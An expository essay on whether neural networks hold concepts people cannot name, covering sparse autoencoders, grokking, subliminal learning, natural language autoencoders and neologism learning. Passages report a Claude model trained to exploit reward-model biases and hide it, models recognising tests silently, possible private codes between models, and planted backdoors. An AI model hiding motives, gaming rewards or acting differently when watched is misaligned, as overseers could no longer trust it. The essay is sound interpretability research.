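The high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 are at the second level of nameability because a phrase is enough to describe them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports 15 of them in one early layer and gives several kinds of evidence that the phrase fits. When the researchers adjusted random noise until each unit responded strongly, every resulting image had fine texture on one side and smooth colour on the other. The photos that activated one unit most included a hummingbird's tiny head feathers against a blurry background. The researchers also rotated artificial patterns and found that each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and that together the units covered the full circle.

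"Object boundary" would be the wrong label for the detectors because they also respond where texture changes within a single object, as between an MP3 player's brushed metal and its shiny screen. However, the next layer uses them to find boundaries, and eight of the 20 units there with the strongest connections to the detectors help to detect boundaries of some kind.

The researchers found similar units in three other networks, each about a third of the way through the network, so the detectors are probably not specific to InceptionV1. They also point out that photographers already have a word, "bokeh", for the look of out-of-focus areas.

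### A formula instead of a word

Addition modulo 113 means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113, so 50 + 80 = 130 gives 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called *grokking*.

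The network represents its inputs as waves of a few frequencies. Imagine a unit that carries one of these waves, so that its activation for the input *a* is cos(2π × 35*a*/113). Its five most active inputs are 0, 42, 71, 84 and 29. A language model asked to describe what these have in common would probably find nothing, or invent something. The pattern appears after multiplying each input by 35 and taking the remainder:

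| Input *a* | Remainder of 35*a* | Place on a circle of 113 steps | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Top | 1.000 |
| 42 | 1 | One step after the top | 0.998 |
| 71 | 112 | One step before the top | 0.998 |
| 84 | 2 | Two steps after the top | 0.994 |
| 29 | 111 | Two steps before the top | 0.994 |

The inputs look scattered on the number line but are neighbours on the circle. The network uses this arrangement to add:

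1. It turns *a* and *b* into the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52.
2. It combines them with identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
3. It scores each possible answer *c* by adding up cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the five frequencies.

For the correct answer, every cosine in the third step is 1. One frequency would not be enough. For 50 + 80, the wave with *k* = 35 gives the correct answer, 17, a score of 1, but it gives 59 a score of 0.998, because 59 is 42 more than 17. With all five waves weighted equally, 17 scores 5 and 59 scores about 0.12.

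Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of these five waves. The sum explained 95% of the variance in the scores, and the error on unseen pairs fell. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) added a control for networks that add modulo 31, comparing the effect of removing the leading frequencies with that of removing random ones.

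The unit can be fully explained using only school trigonometry. It resisted naming because a list of its top inputs was the wrong thing to look at. For anyone who knows trigonometry, it sits on the second level, because a formula describes it briefly. However, the formula describes these particular networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

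*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) expected exact analysis of operations other than modular addition to be challenging, since not all of them have known analytical algorithms. Networks that perform modular multiplication seemed to use all frequencies instead of a few, so a researcher in 2024 could reasonably have suspected that the computation had no compact description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributed this apparent use of all frequencies to the method of analysis. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which is 17 modulo 113. When the paper analysed a network with waves over the exponents instead of over the numbers themselves, only a few frequencies remained, and the network turned out to be adding exponents.

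### The wrong unit of analysis

No single label fits the InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, although each of these has an ordinary name. A sparse autoencoder can separate mixtures like this, but it can also split a concept in unnatural ways. When one "San Francisco" feature becomes eleven in a larger autoencoder, some of the eleven may be hard to describe even though the original was easy.

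*Feature absorption* produces stranger results, such as a feature for "Asia except India". *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains absorption with the example that India implies Asia. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions for "Asia" and "India". A passage about Japan gives the activation (1, 0), if we ignore anything specific to Japan, and a passage about India gives (1, 1). An autoencoder with one feature for each direction needs both features, each with value 1, to represent the passage about India, so its sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the India feature points along (1, 1) instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone with the value √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The encoder then has to keep the Asia feature off for India, for example by computing ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂), which is 1 for Japan and 0 for India.

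*A is for Absorption* (2024) showed in toy models that absorption minimises the sparsity penalty. A weaker form appeared even when the narrower feature sometimes occurred without the broader one, and in autoencoders that keep only the *k* largest values.

In this example, the network has only two ordinary directions, one for Asia and one for India, and the autoencoder's penalty produces the "Asia except India" feature. The feature could easily be mistaken for a machine-only concept because nobody uses that category, the feature responds to it consistently, and steering with it would change the output.

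Researchers detect absorption by comparing a feature with a probe. If a feature should be active on words starting with "S", they train a probe on first letters and look for words that the probe gets right but the feature misses. If another feature active on those words points in the probe's direction, it has absorbed part of the concept. This check works because people can label words by their first letter. Nobody could train such a probe for a distinction that people don't have, so if a concept used only by the network were absorbed, it would be difficult to tell from a collection of unrelated fragments.

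Researchers can also choose too narrow a label for a feature that is easy to name. Ronge and colleagues tested a feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" and found that it was also active on a photographer's camera exposure. Suppressing it also reduced references to exposure in text about photography. They suggest that the feature may combine several human concepts, the label may be wrong, or steering may have failed. A simple alternative is that the feature tracks the word "exposure", which would put it on the first level.

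### Quantities instead of categories

A label such as "coffee" suits a feature that is either on or off, but some of what a network represents may vary continuously. Engels and colleagues, cited by Pierucci and colleagues, found that language models represent weekdays and months as circles and use the circles for modular arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Saturday.

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbours are about 51° apart. A single direction that points at Tuesday has a projection of 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and −0.22 for Sunday and Thursday. An explainer might reasonably label it "Tuesday" or "early in the week". Neither label describes the circle, which makes it possible to add two days by rotating through 103°. Numbers could similarly lie on a helix, which combines position along a line with position on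 a circle that repeats every ten. Then 47 and 57 would be at the same angle but at different heights.

In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues studied a related task in which a language model has to keep track of line length. For illustration, suppose a model stores the number of characters since the last line break as a point on a curve, and an autoencoder covers the curve with 20 features. One feature might be active only between 36 and 44 characters. The passages that activate it most could be about tax law, football or cooking, and if the display reflows the text, a reader can't see that they share a position in the line. An expert would probably dismiss the feature as noise, although "about 40 characters into the line" describes it accurately.

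In these cases the quantity is familiar, and the difficulty comes from reading features one at a time. Pierucci and colleagues rightly separate the shape of a representation from whether people can translate it. The days of the week, for example, can lie on a curve, and a single straight direction might represent something nobody can describe.

### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Adversarial examples are stronger candidates for machine-only concepts. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute them to *non-robust features*, patterns in the data that are highly predictive but brittle and therefore incomprehensible to people. On this account, the faint noise that makes a classifier label a panda as a gibbon contains patterns that correlate with gibbons in the training photos.

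A simplified calculation shows how a pattern can be both reliable and invisible. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and each photo has 10,000 pixels that vary independently by about 0.2. In cat photos, half of the pixels are 0.01 brighter than in dog photos and half are 0.01 darker, in a fixed, scrambled arrangement that nobody would see. If a classifier flips the sign of the darker half and averages all the pixels, the random variation shrinks to 0.2/√10,000 = 0.002, but the difference between cats and dogs is still 0.01, five times as large. A cut-off halfway between them is right more than 99% of the time. Adding the same pattern to a dog photo changes each pixel by only 0.01 and makes the classifier label it "cat".

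To test whether the noise that fools a classifier contains patterns found in real images, researchers can add noise to photos of dogs until a classifier answers "cat", label the photos "cat", and train a new network on them. A person would see only mislabelled dogs. If the new network could then recognize ordinary cats, it must have learned something from the noise that real cat photos share. Ilyas and colleagues report that non-robust features are widespread in standard datasets.

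*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that these patterns should be called features. It counts a feature as truly useful only if it gives good representations under different training methods. A pattern that helps under only one method may be a shortcut for one task that carries little information about cats. It could still be a machine-only concept in the sense that a network represents and uses it, but it would be a weaker example of what Schut and colleagues call a unit of knowledge, since a learner trained in another way would gain little from it.

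Calling brittle features incomprehensible also requires an argument. In the example above, a researcher could write down the pattern exactly, as a list of 10,000 plus and minus signs, without being able to say what it is a pattern of. Pierucci and colleagues call this the difference between designating a representation and interpreting it. If people could learn to recognize such a pattern once its contrast was increased, it would belong to the third level rather than the fourth. Until someone tries this with real examples, non-robust features are only candidates for the fourth level.

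### Preferences passed on through numbers

In *subliminal learning*, a model acquires a preference from data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated their experiment as follows:

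1. Instruct a language model, the *teacher*, to love a particular animal or person.
2. Have it continue lists of random numbers 30,000 times. Discard anything in the wrong format and keep 10,000 of the lists.
3. Train a copy of the original model, the *student*, on those lists.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal or person.

A control student learns from lists written without the instruction. In one case with the model Qwen2.5-7B, the control student mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of the Trump-loving teacher mentioned him in about 78%. The effect varied a lot. Students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals *less* often than the control did, and Ministral-8B showed almost no effect.

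The signal in a teacher model's number lists may be a slight change in how often each number appears, too small to see in one list but large enough to matter over thousands. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell lists written by a panda-loving teacher from control lists, and it reached an AUC of only 0.53, close to guessing. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random draw from the distribution of the teacher's first numbers, which removes any information in the order. In one run, the measured transfer was 0.617 with these resampled lists, 0.671 with the real ones and 0.025 with control lists.

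*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) explains how a preference could get into the numbers. Telling a model to love cats changes its activations, and the average change gives a direction that can be added to other activations. Adding it makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes the numbers it writes. The filter removes any mention of cats but leaves the changed numbers. A student that starts from the same weights can predict those numbers better by shifting its own activations in a similar direction, which makes it like cats. The same numbers don't help a different model find its own "cat" direction, because that direction changes its numbers in a different way.

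Their experiments support most of this account. Adding the student's learned direction to the original model produced the preference, and undoing the shift along it in the student removed more than half of the effect. For 16 animals, how well steering worked predicted how well the preference transferred, with a correlation of 0.75 in Qwen. Steering did not produce a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Blank and colleagues don't claim that one direction explains everything, and they mainly studied teachers that had received an instruction.

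The student therefore acquires something largely nameable, even though the data that transmits it isn't, but the name may need adjusting. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained only on numbers came to represent unrelated images as closer to their teacher's trait, such as an animal or a colour. The shift was about as strong when the teacher hated the trait as when it loved it, so "owl" may describe the shift better than "love of owls". In text, students of owl-hating teachers never named owls as their favourite, while students of owl-loving teachers did so in 9% of answers.

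Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with random directions. Students learned these too, but without acquiring any recognizable trait. These directions stand for nothing, since the researchers picked them at random, yet they can affect a model's output and pass from one model to another through data. An unnameable direction that does both is therefore not necessarily a machine-only concept.

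Transfer also occurs only under narrow conditions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines LoRA, a low-compute training method that freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to them. The *rank* of the correction limits how many independent directions it can change. The untrained Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers about its favourite animal. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 20.8% of answers at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512.

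The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and Blank and colleagues found the same in three models. It also shrank substantially when the system prompt differed between training and testing. At rank 32, replacing "You are Qwen" with "You are ChatGPT" at test time reduced the wolf figure from 50.4% to 19.9%. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel. It remains a risk for companies that train one model on another's output, but it is poor evidence that models share a vocabulary hidden from people.

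### What the autoencoder leaves out

Labels can only describe the part of an activation *x* that an autoencoder reconstructs, *x̂*, and not the error *r* = *x* − *x̂*. Ordinary causes can make this error large, although Engels and colleagues call what sparse autoencoders fail to explain "dark matter," which suggests something exotic.

One source of a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error is the sparsity penalty. Suppose an activation has a "coffee" component of 5, and the autoencoder has a perfect coffee feature with value *f*. Training minimises (5 − *f*)² + λ*f*, where λ is the strength of the penalty. This is smallest at *f* = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the feature's value is 4.5, so a tenth of the coffee signal ends up in the error even though the autoencoder found the concept.

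Another cause is a shortage of features. Ronge and colleagues report that Anthropic believed its largest autoencoder, with about 34 million features, was orders of magnitude short of a complete set, although Anthropic did not precisely define a complete set. A town that rarely appears in the training text may not get its own feature. Part of its signal would then go into the autoencoder's error, and the town would be unlabelled even though it is not hard to name.

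Approximating a curved representation with a fixed set of directions also leaves errors. If eight evenly spaced directions cover a circle and only one can be active at a time, a point halfway between two of them is 22.5° from each. The best reconstruction is then off by sin 22.5°, or about 38%, of the point's length. To a researcher who didn't know about the circle, this error would look like a meaningless vector.

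If replacing *x* with *x̂* during a run makes the network's predictions worse, the network was using something in the error *r*. Training larger autoencoders helps separate the causes of the error, because a rare town should leave the error once it gets its own feature. A part of the error that persists at every size and still affects the output would be a more serious candidate for a machine-only concept, though it could also be a familiar quantity that the network doesn't store as a sum of a few directions.

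## Describing network states in free text and in new words

A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into features, and a language model then labels each one with a phrase. Two newer methods use language more directly. The natural language autoencoder trains one model to describe a whole activation in ordinary sentences, so individual features don't need labels. Neologism learning adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trains that word to stand for a behaviour.

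Both methods score a description by whether a model that receives it can recover the activation or the behaviour from it, so no one needs to know the right answer in advance. A good score could mean that the description translates the network's concept into terms people understand, or only that the text carries enough information for a machine.

### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Anthropic's version of the free-text method comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It uses two extra copies of the language model under study, a *verbalizer* and a *reconstructor*. Training works as follows:

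1. Run the original model on some text and record its activation *h* at one token, in a layer about two-thirds of the way through. Scale *h* to length 1.
2. Insert *h* into a fixed prompt for the verbalizer, in the place where a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Give the reconstructor only the description. It outputs an estimate *ĥ* of the activation.
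4. Measure the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². Adjust the reconstructor by ordinary gradient descent to reduce it. Train the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that led to small errors more likely.

The score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − (average error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean). If the average error is 0.15 and the average squared distance is 0.5, the score is 0.7.

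An untrained copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a word, because it has never received one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a *warm start*, training the verbalizer and reconstructor on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude read passages and described what a language model would be "thinking about" where each one stopped. This gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4, which reinforcement learning raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

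The method uses no list of concepts, but its warm start brings in human ones. The verbalizer begins with Claude's way of describing a language model's processing in English, and the style of those first descriptions persists through training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

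The best evidence for these descriptions comes from cases where researchers could check them against other evidence. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language. They later found such examples in the training data.

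The researchers also edited descriptions to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Claude was completing a rhyming couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "carrots" to "cheese" and "habit" to "house", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

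That edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description and steered Claude with the difference between the two reconstructions. Claude then gave odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't add the word "odd" or any number. So "reward" and "penalty" seem to have roughly their ordinary meaning for the reconstructor. But the experiment was fragile and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

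Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor with access to the descriptions but not the training data found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% using other tools. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about the biases, and it may have drawn part of the answer from them instead of from the activation. An auditor may not care where the answer came from, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that the text describes the activation.

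The descriptions also suggest that Claude sometimes represents that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic reports signs of this on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in under 1% of ordinary conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on. There is no known right answer to compare these rates with, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they steered the model towards representing a test and tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model wrote that it was being tested. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but the descriptions did not mention a test even for tokens next to those statements.

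### Invented details

Descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. One description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than names and quotations, and claims repeated in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

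These checks are possible because the original text is available. A claim about what the model was planning can't be checked this way, and the researchers warn that their results cover only claims about the text. They advise reading descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important with another method.

The score doesn't penalise a false claim if the claim helps the reconstructor. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims increased the error most, but removing a false claim related to the passage increased it more than removing an unrelated one. For example, the name of the wrong Korean chronicle still indicates that the passage is about Korean history. Both trends were noisy.

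### Could the text be a private code?

A description can carry far more information than its ordinary meaning conveys. A text of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can encode 500 × log₂ 100,000, or about 8,300 bits. If an activation has 3,584 independent, normally distributed entries, explaining 70% of their variance takes at least ½ log₂(1/0.3), or about 0.87 bits per entry, by a standard result in information theory. That is about 3,100 bits in total, and real entries need fewer because they are correlated. Two models that learned the same code could therefore use arbitrary strings of tokens to reach the scores that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report.

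In early experiments without the warm start, some runs ended in garbled text even though the reconstruction score went up. A good score alone therefore can't show that the text describes the network's state in a way people can understand.

The researchers tested the final models for hidden codes by rewriting their descriptions. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, and the gap did not grow during training. Summarising them in two or three sentences reduced the score much more, but a summary also leaves out information. These results are good evidence against a code based on exact wording or word order. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think enough training would probably produce one.

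The rewriting tests are less able to detect a code based on meanings. If the verbalizer and reconstructor both came to use "a children's story about a fox" for some state that has nothing to do with foxes, the code would survive paraphrase and translation, and a person reading it would be misled. The experiments with "penalty" and "mouse" make such a code less likely for the few, familiar concepts they covered, because changing the words changed the output as their ordinary meanings predict.

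Results on separate tasks also show that reconstruction can improve without making the descriptions much more useful to a reader. In five kinds of test, another model had to recover known facts from the descriptions. Performance improved over training, but in a classification test it rose only from 83% to 86% for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper lists several possible reasons, including noise in the test and missing information that is hard to put into words.

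The verbalizer may not have access to some information. For example, a model with a planted backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, may be unable to state the trigger even when other techniques can detect it. Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it could also infer something that the activation doesn't encode and include it in the description. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this.

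### What a model is disposed to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), another Anthropic paper, looks for the part of an activation that a model can put into words. It does this without training a second model to write descriptions, by finding a direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. Moving an activation along the "soccer" direction makes the model more likely to say "soccer", either immediately or later in the text.

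To find these directions, the researchers compute how a small change to an activation *h* would affect the final layer. To a first approximation the effect is linear, so a matrix of derivatives (a *Jacobian*) describes it. This matrix differs between texts, so they average it over positions in a thousand texts. The resulting matrix *J* for each layer keeps general effects and reduces those specific to one text. If the model's output layer uses a vector *u* to score the word "soccer", the direction for "soccer" is *v* = *J*ᵀ*u*, and the projection of *h* on *v* measures how strongly the word is present. Sorting all tokens by this score gives a readable list.

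There are more tokens than dimensions, so these token directions together can cover the whole activation space. The *J-space* is much smaller because it includes only sums of a few token directions with weights of zero or more. The researchers usually allow at most 25 directions in each sum.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the list just before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer component of the activation with an equally strong rugby component, the model answered "Rugby".

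They then measured how much of a concept's representation lies in this small space. They took the model's activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside carried a median of only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping concepts with that part alone put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space through the remainder at later layers, that 5% rate fell to zero.

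The same pattern holds for activations as a whole. In the middle layers, about 25 token directions are typically active at once, and they explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explain. Removing the strongest of them left the model able to write fluently, classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on multi-step reasoning fell close to zero, so the share of variance that directions explain is a poor guide to their importance.

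The other 90% also includes concepts that people can name. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in Claude's J-space while it read a Spanish passage. Claude then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so the network must have represented the language outside the J-space as well.

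Gurnee and colleagues found the same for grammar. A model correctly continued a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing in the list, and the word appeared only when the model had to say when the events took place. Sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space are mostly about syntax and bookkeeping. The J-space therefore contains what the model can readily report, and people may have good words for things inside or outside it.

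The choice of question can also reveal a hidden quantity. When Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to silently count the characters in each line, the list at the end of a 40-character line included "forty", along with 39, 41 and 43. This is a useful complement to reading the passages that activate a feature, because a feature for position in a line can look like noise to someone reading them.

However, the method also has a fixed vocabulary, since it can name only what a single token can name. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. At some positions, the top words make no sense to the researchers. They can't tell from the lens whether these words reflect noise, a concept without a single-token name, or real content that they fail to recognise, such as a machine-only concept.

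### The case for new words

Free text describes a network's state in words that already exist. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should invent new ones. Their argument has four premises:

1. People and machines divide up the world differently, even where their concepts seem to match.
2. Understanding and controlling a machine are therefore problems of communication. People need to refer to the machine's concepts, and they need to convey their own to it.
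3. Good communication needs a middle level of detail. A record of every calculation in a network is too detailed to use, while "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material" is too vague to tell anyone when to trust it. The words that survive in a language tend to strike a balance. There is no word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one particular table, and few words are as general as "thing".
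4. Researchers want to find familiar concepts in networks and tend to see them there. A new name, such as the one they would give the sentiment neuron, makes this less likely.

They conclude that new words would let people refer briefly to a machine's concepts, combine them with ordinary language, and avoid assuming too much about them.

The strongest objection to coining new words is that existing ones are enough. People often explain new things by combining familiar ideas, so researchers may only need better ways to turn a network's states into ordinary descriptions. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a description may exist for any concept, though it could be long and cumbersome. They reply that without short words it is hard to communicate and to build new expressions. This is a good argument for coining words as a convenience, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in their title,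 that AI can't be understood with existing words.

The natural language autoencoder describes network states in existing words, as opponents of Hewitt and colleagues want. Its descriptions explain 60–80% of the variance, which supports the opponents, although some of the claims in them are false. The remaining 20–40% doesn't settle the dispute, because it could come from ordinary shortcomings such as limited training rather than a lack of suitable words. Hewitt and colleagues do have a point about convenience, since a 500-token description is too long to use as part of a sentence.

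They also doubt that larger models will come to share human concepts on their own. They think adversarial examples will probably persist, and that superhuman systems should widen the gap between human and machine concepts because people don't yet know how to do what those systems do. They also question whether a complete map of a network's circuits would explain everything. They doubt that such maps can scale to large networks, and point out that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without understanding it in a meaningful sense.

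The last view is that an explanation should be exact and leave out as little as possible. Hewitt and colleagues ask whether it should stop at circuits, single units, the code, or the atoms in the chip, which is a fair reply to anyone who demands complete detail. But an explanation at a middle level of detail doesn't always need a new word. The explanation of modular addition as a sum of five waves is short, predicts what the network does, and uses only school trigonometry.

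A new word also doesn't provide understanding by itself. Hewitt and colleagues recognise this and say that a useful new word should refer to something a learner can grasp. In a small experiment, they had the language model Gemma score its own answers to many questions, then trained a new word to stand for the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring answers. When they used this word to ask for "extremely" good answers, the average score was 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. One such pair of requests produced an effusive recipe and a refusal. The word helped the researchers learn something about Gemma's preferences, but they could state what they had learned in ordinary English.

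### Training a single new word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, turned this idea into a method that can be tested. A language model represents each word in its vocabulary as a vector, called the word's *embedding*. The method adds one new embedding and leaves the rest of the model unchanged:

1. Start the new embedding as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate" or "single".
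2. Collect questions and add a request to each, such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. Pair each one with a response that shows the desired behaviour and with the model's normal response. For each simple concept, the researchers used 700 questions and 2,100 examples.
3. Adjust only the new embedding, to make the desired responses more probable, both in absolute terms and relative to the normal ones.
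4. Ask the model what the word means, either by requesting synonyms or through a questionnaire. The researchers call the answer a *self-verbalization*.
5. Put the answer back into the request in place of the new word, and measure whether it has the same effect. This is *plug-in evaluation*.

The model never receives a description of the word during training, so any correct answer in step 4 must come from the embedding's effect on the model. For a word trained on incorrect answers, Gemma-3-4B-IT wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

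The score is the percentage of the gap between normal and desired behaviour that a word or description closes. Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for the "single sentence" concept averaged 1.2. A request that brings the average down to 15.8 closes (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 65%, of the gap. Scores exceed 100% if the effect is stronger than in the training examples.

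| Concept | New word | First synonym | Best synonym | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | −1% | 24% | 39% |
| Short text | 105% | 36% | 58% | 110% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 86% | 86% | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 2% | 5% | 32% |
| Flattery | 103% | 17% | 33% | 100% |
| Refusal | 95% | 23% | 44% | 76% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 13% | 24% | 127% |
| Average | 92% | 25% | 39% | 83% |

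To produce the long descriptions, Gemma answered twelve questions, and a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condensed the answers into one instruction. On average, these descriptions worked almost as well as the trained words, while single synonyms worked much less well.

New words can also be combined, as the position paper suggested they might be. Hewitt and colleagues trained three together, for answers that are short, that contain more numbers, and that have a higher probability under Gemini than a reference answer. The third property is hard to recognise by reading. The new word for it succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. For short answers, the five examples succeeded more often than the new word, 92% to 74%. When a request called for all three properties, the combined score was 0.48 with new words and 0.39 with examples.

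### Words that only machines treat as synonyms

In an early trial, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to mean single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms, one of which was "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's median length from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers use the term *machine-only synonyms* for words that people see as unrelated but that cause similar behaviour in models.

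"Lack" is the clearest case in their work of a word that scored well but didn't translate the network's state into terms people understand. A person asked for "a lack answer" would not know that this meant a brief one. The success with Gemini also shows that testing a description on a second model doesn't establish that people would understand it, at least when the models are closely related. The same caution applies to the rewriting tests for natural language autoencoders if a language model does the paraphrasing, because it could preserve an association that models share and people don't.

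Some of the other synonyms seem to reflect the word that the embedding started from more than anything that training added. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The embedding for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The synonyms for the "like" embedding had almost no effect when plugged in. "Precise" closed 48% of the gap for short answers, but it isn't very surprising that asking for a precise answer produces a shorter one. The effects are at least specific to some words, since "record", a synonym that Gemma gave for single-sentence answers, had no effect on length.

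High scores for long descriptions can also be misleading. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, more than the trained word, but its instructions were to reply with a random word or string of characters, avoid complete sentences, refuse to engage fully and make spelling mistakes. Such answers are wrong, so the judge gave them high scores for wrongness, but the training examples scored lower on average. Someone who read only the description would expect gibberish, when the concept was simply incorrect answers.

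The result for "like" shows the opposite problem. "Use the word *like* very often" would be a perfect and easily understood translation, yet the long description closed only 32% of the gap. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemma used "like" more often in its questionnaire answers without describing the habit, and that Gemini picked up on this. A poor score can therefore mean that the model failed to report a concept that is easy to name.

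We can see where the scores go wrong because the researchers chose all seven concepts and could already describe them. With a concept that nobody knew in advance, there would be no correct description for comparison, and "lack" would look like a discovery about what the concept means. A better test would be to give people the description and ask them to pick out new examples of the concept. They could do this with "answers in a single sentence" but not with "lack" alone.

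## Whether networks and humans converge on the same concepts

The case for new words depends on people and networks having different concepts. Many researchers expect the difference to be small, and some expect it to disappear as networks improve.

### Reasons to expect shared concepts

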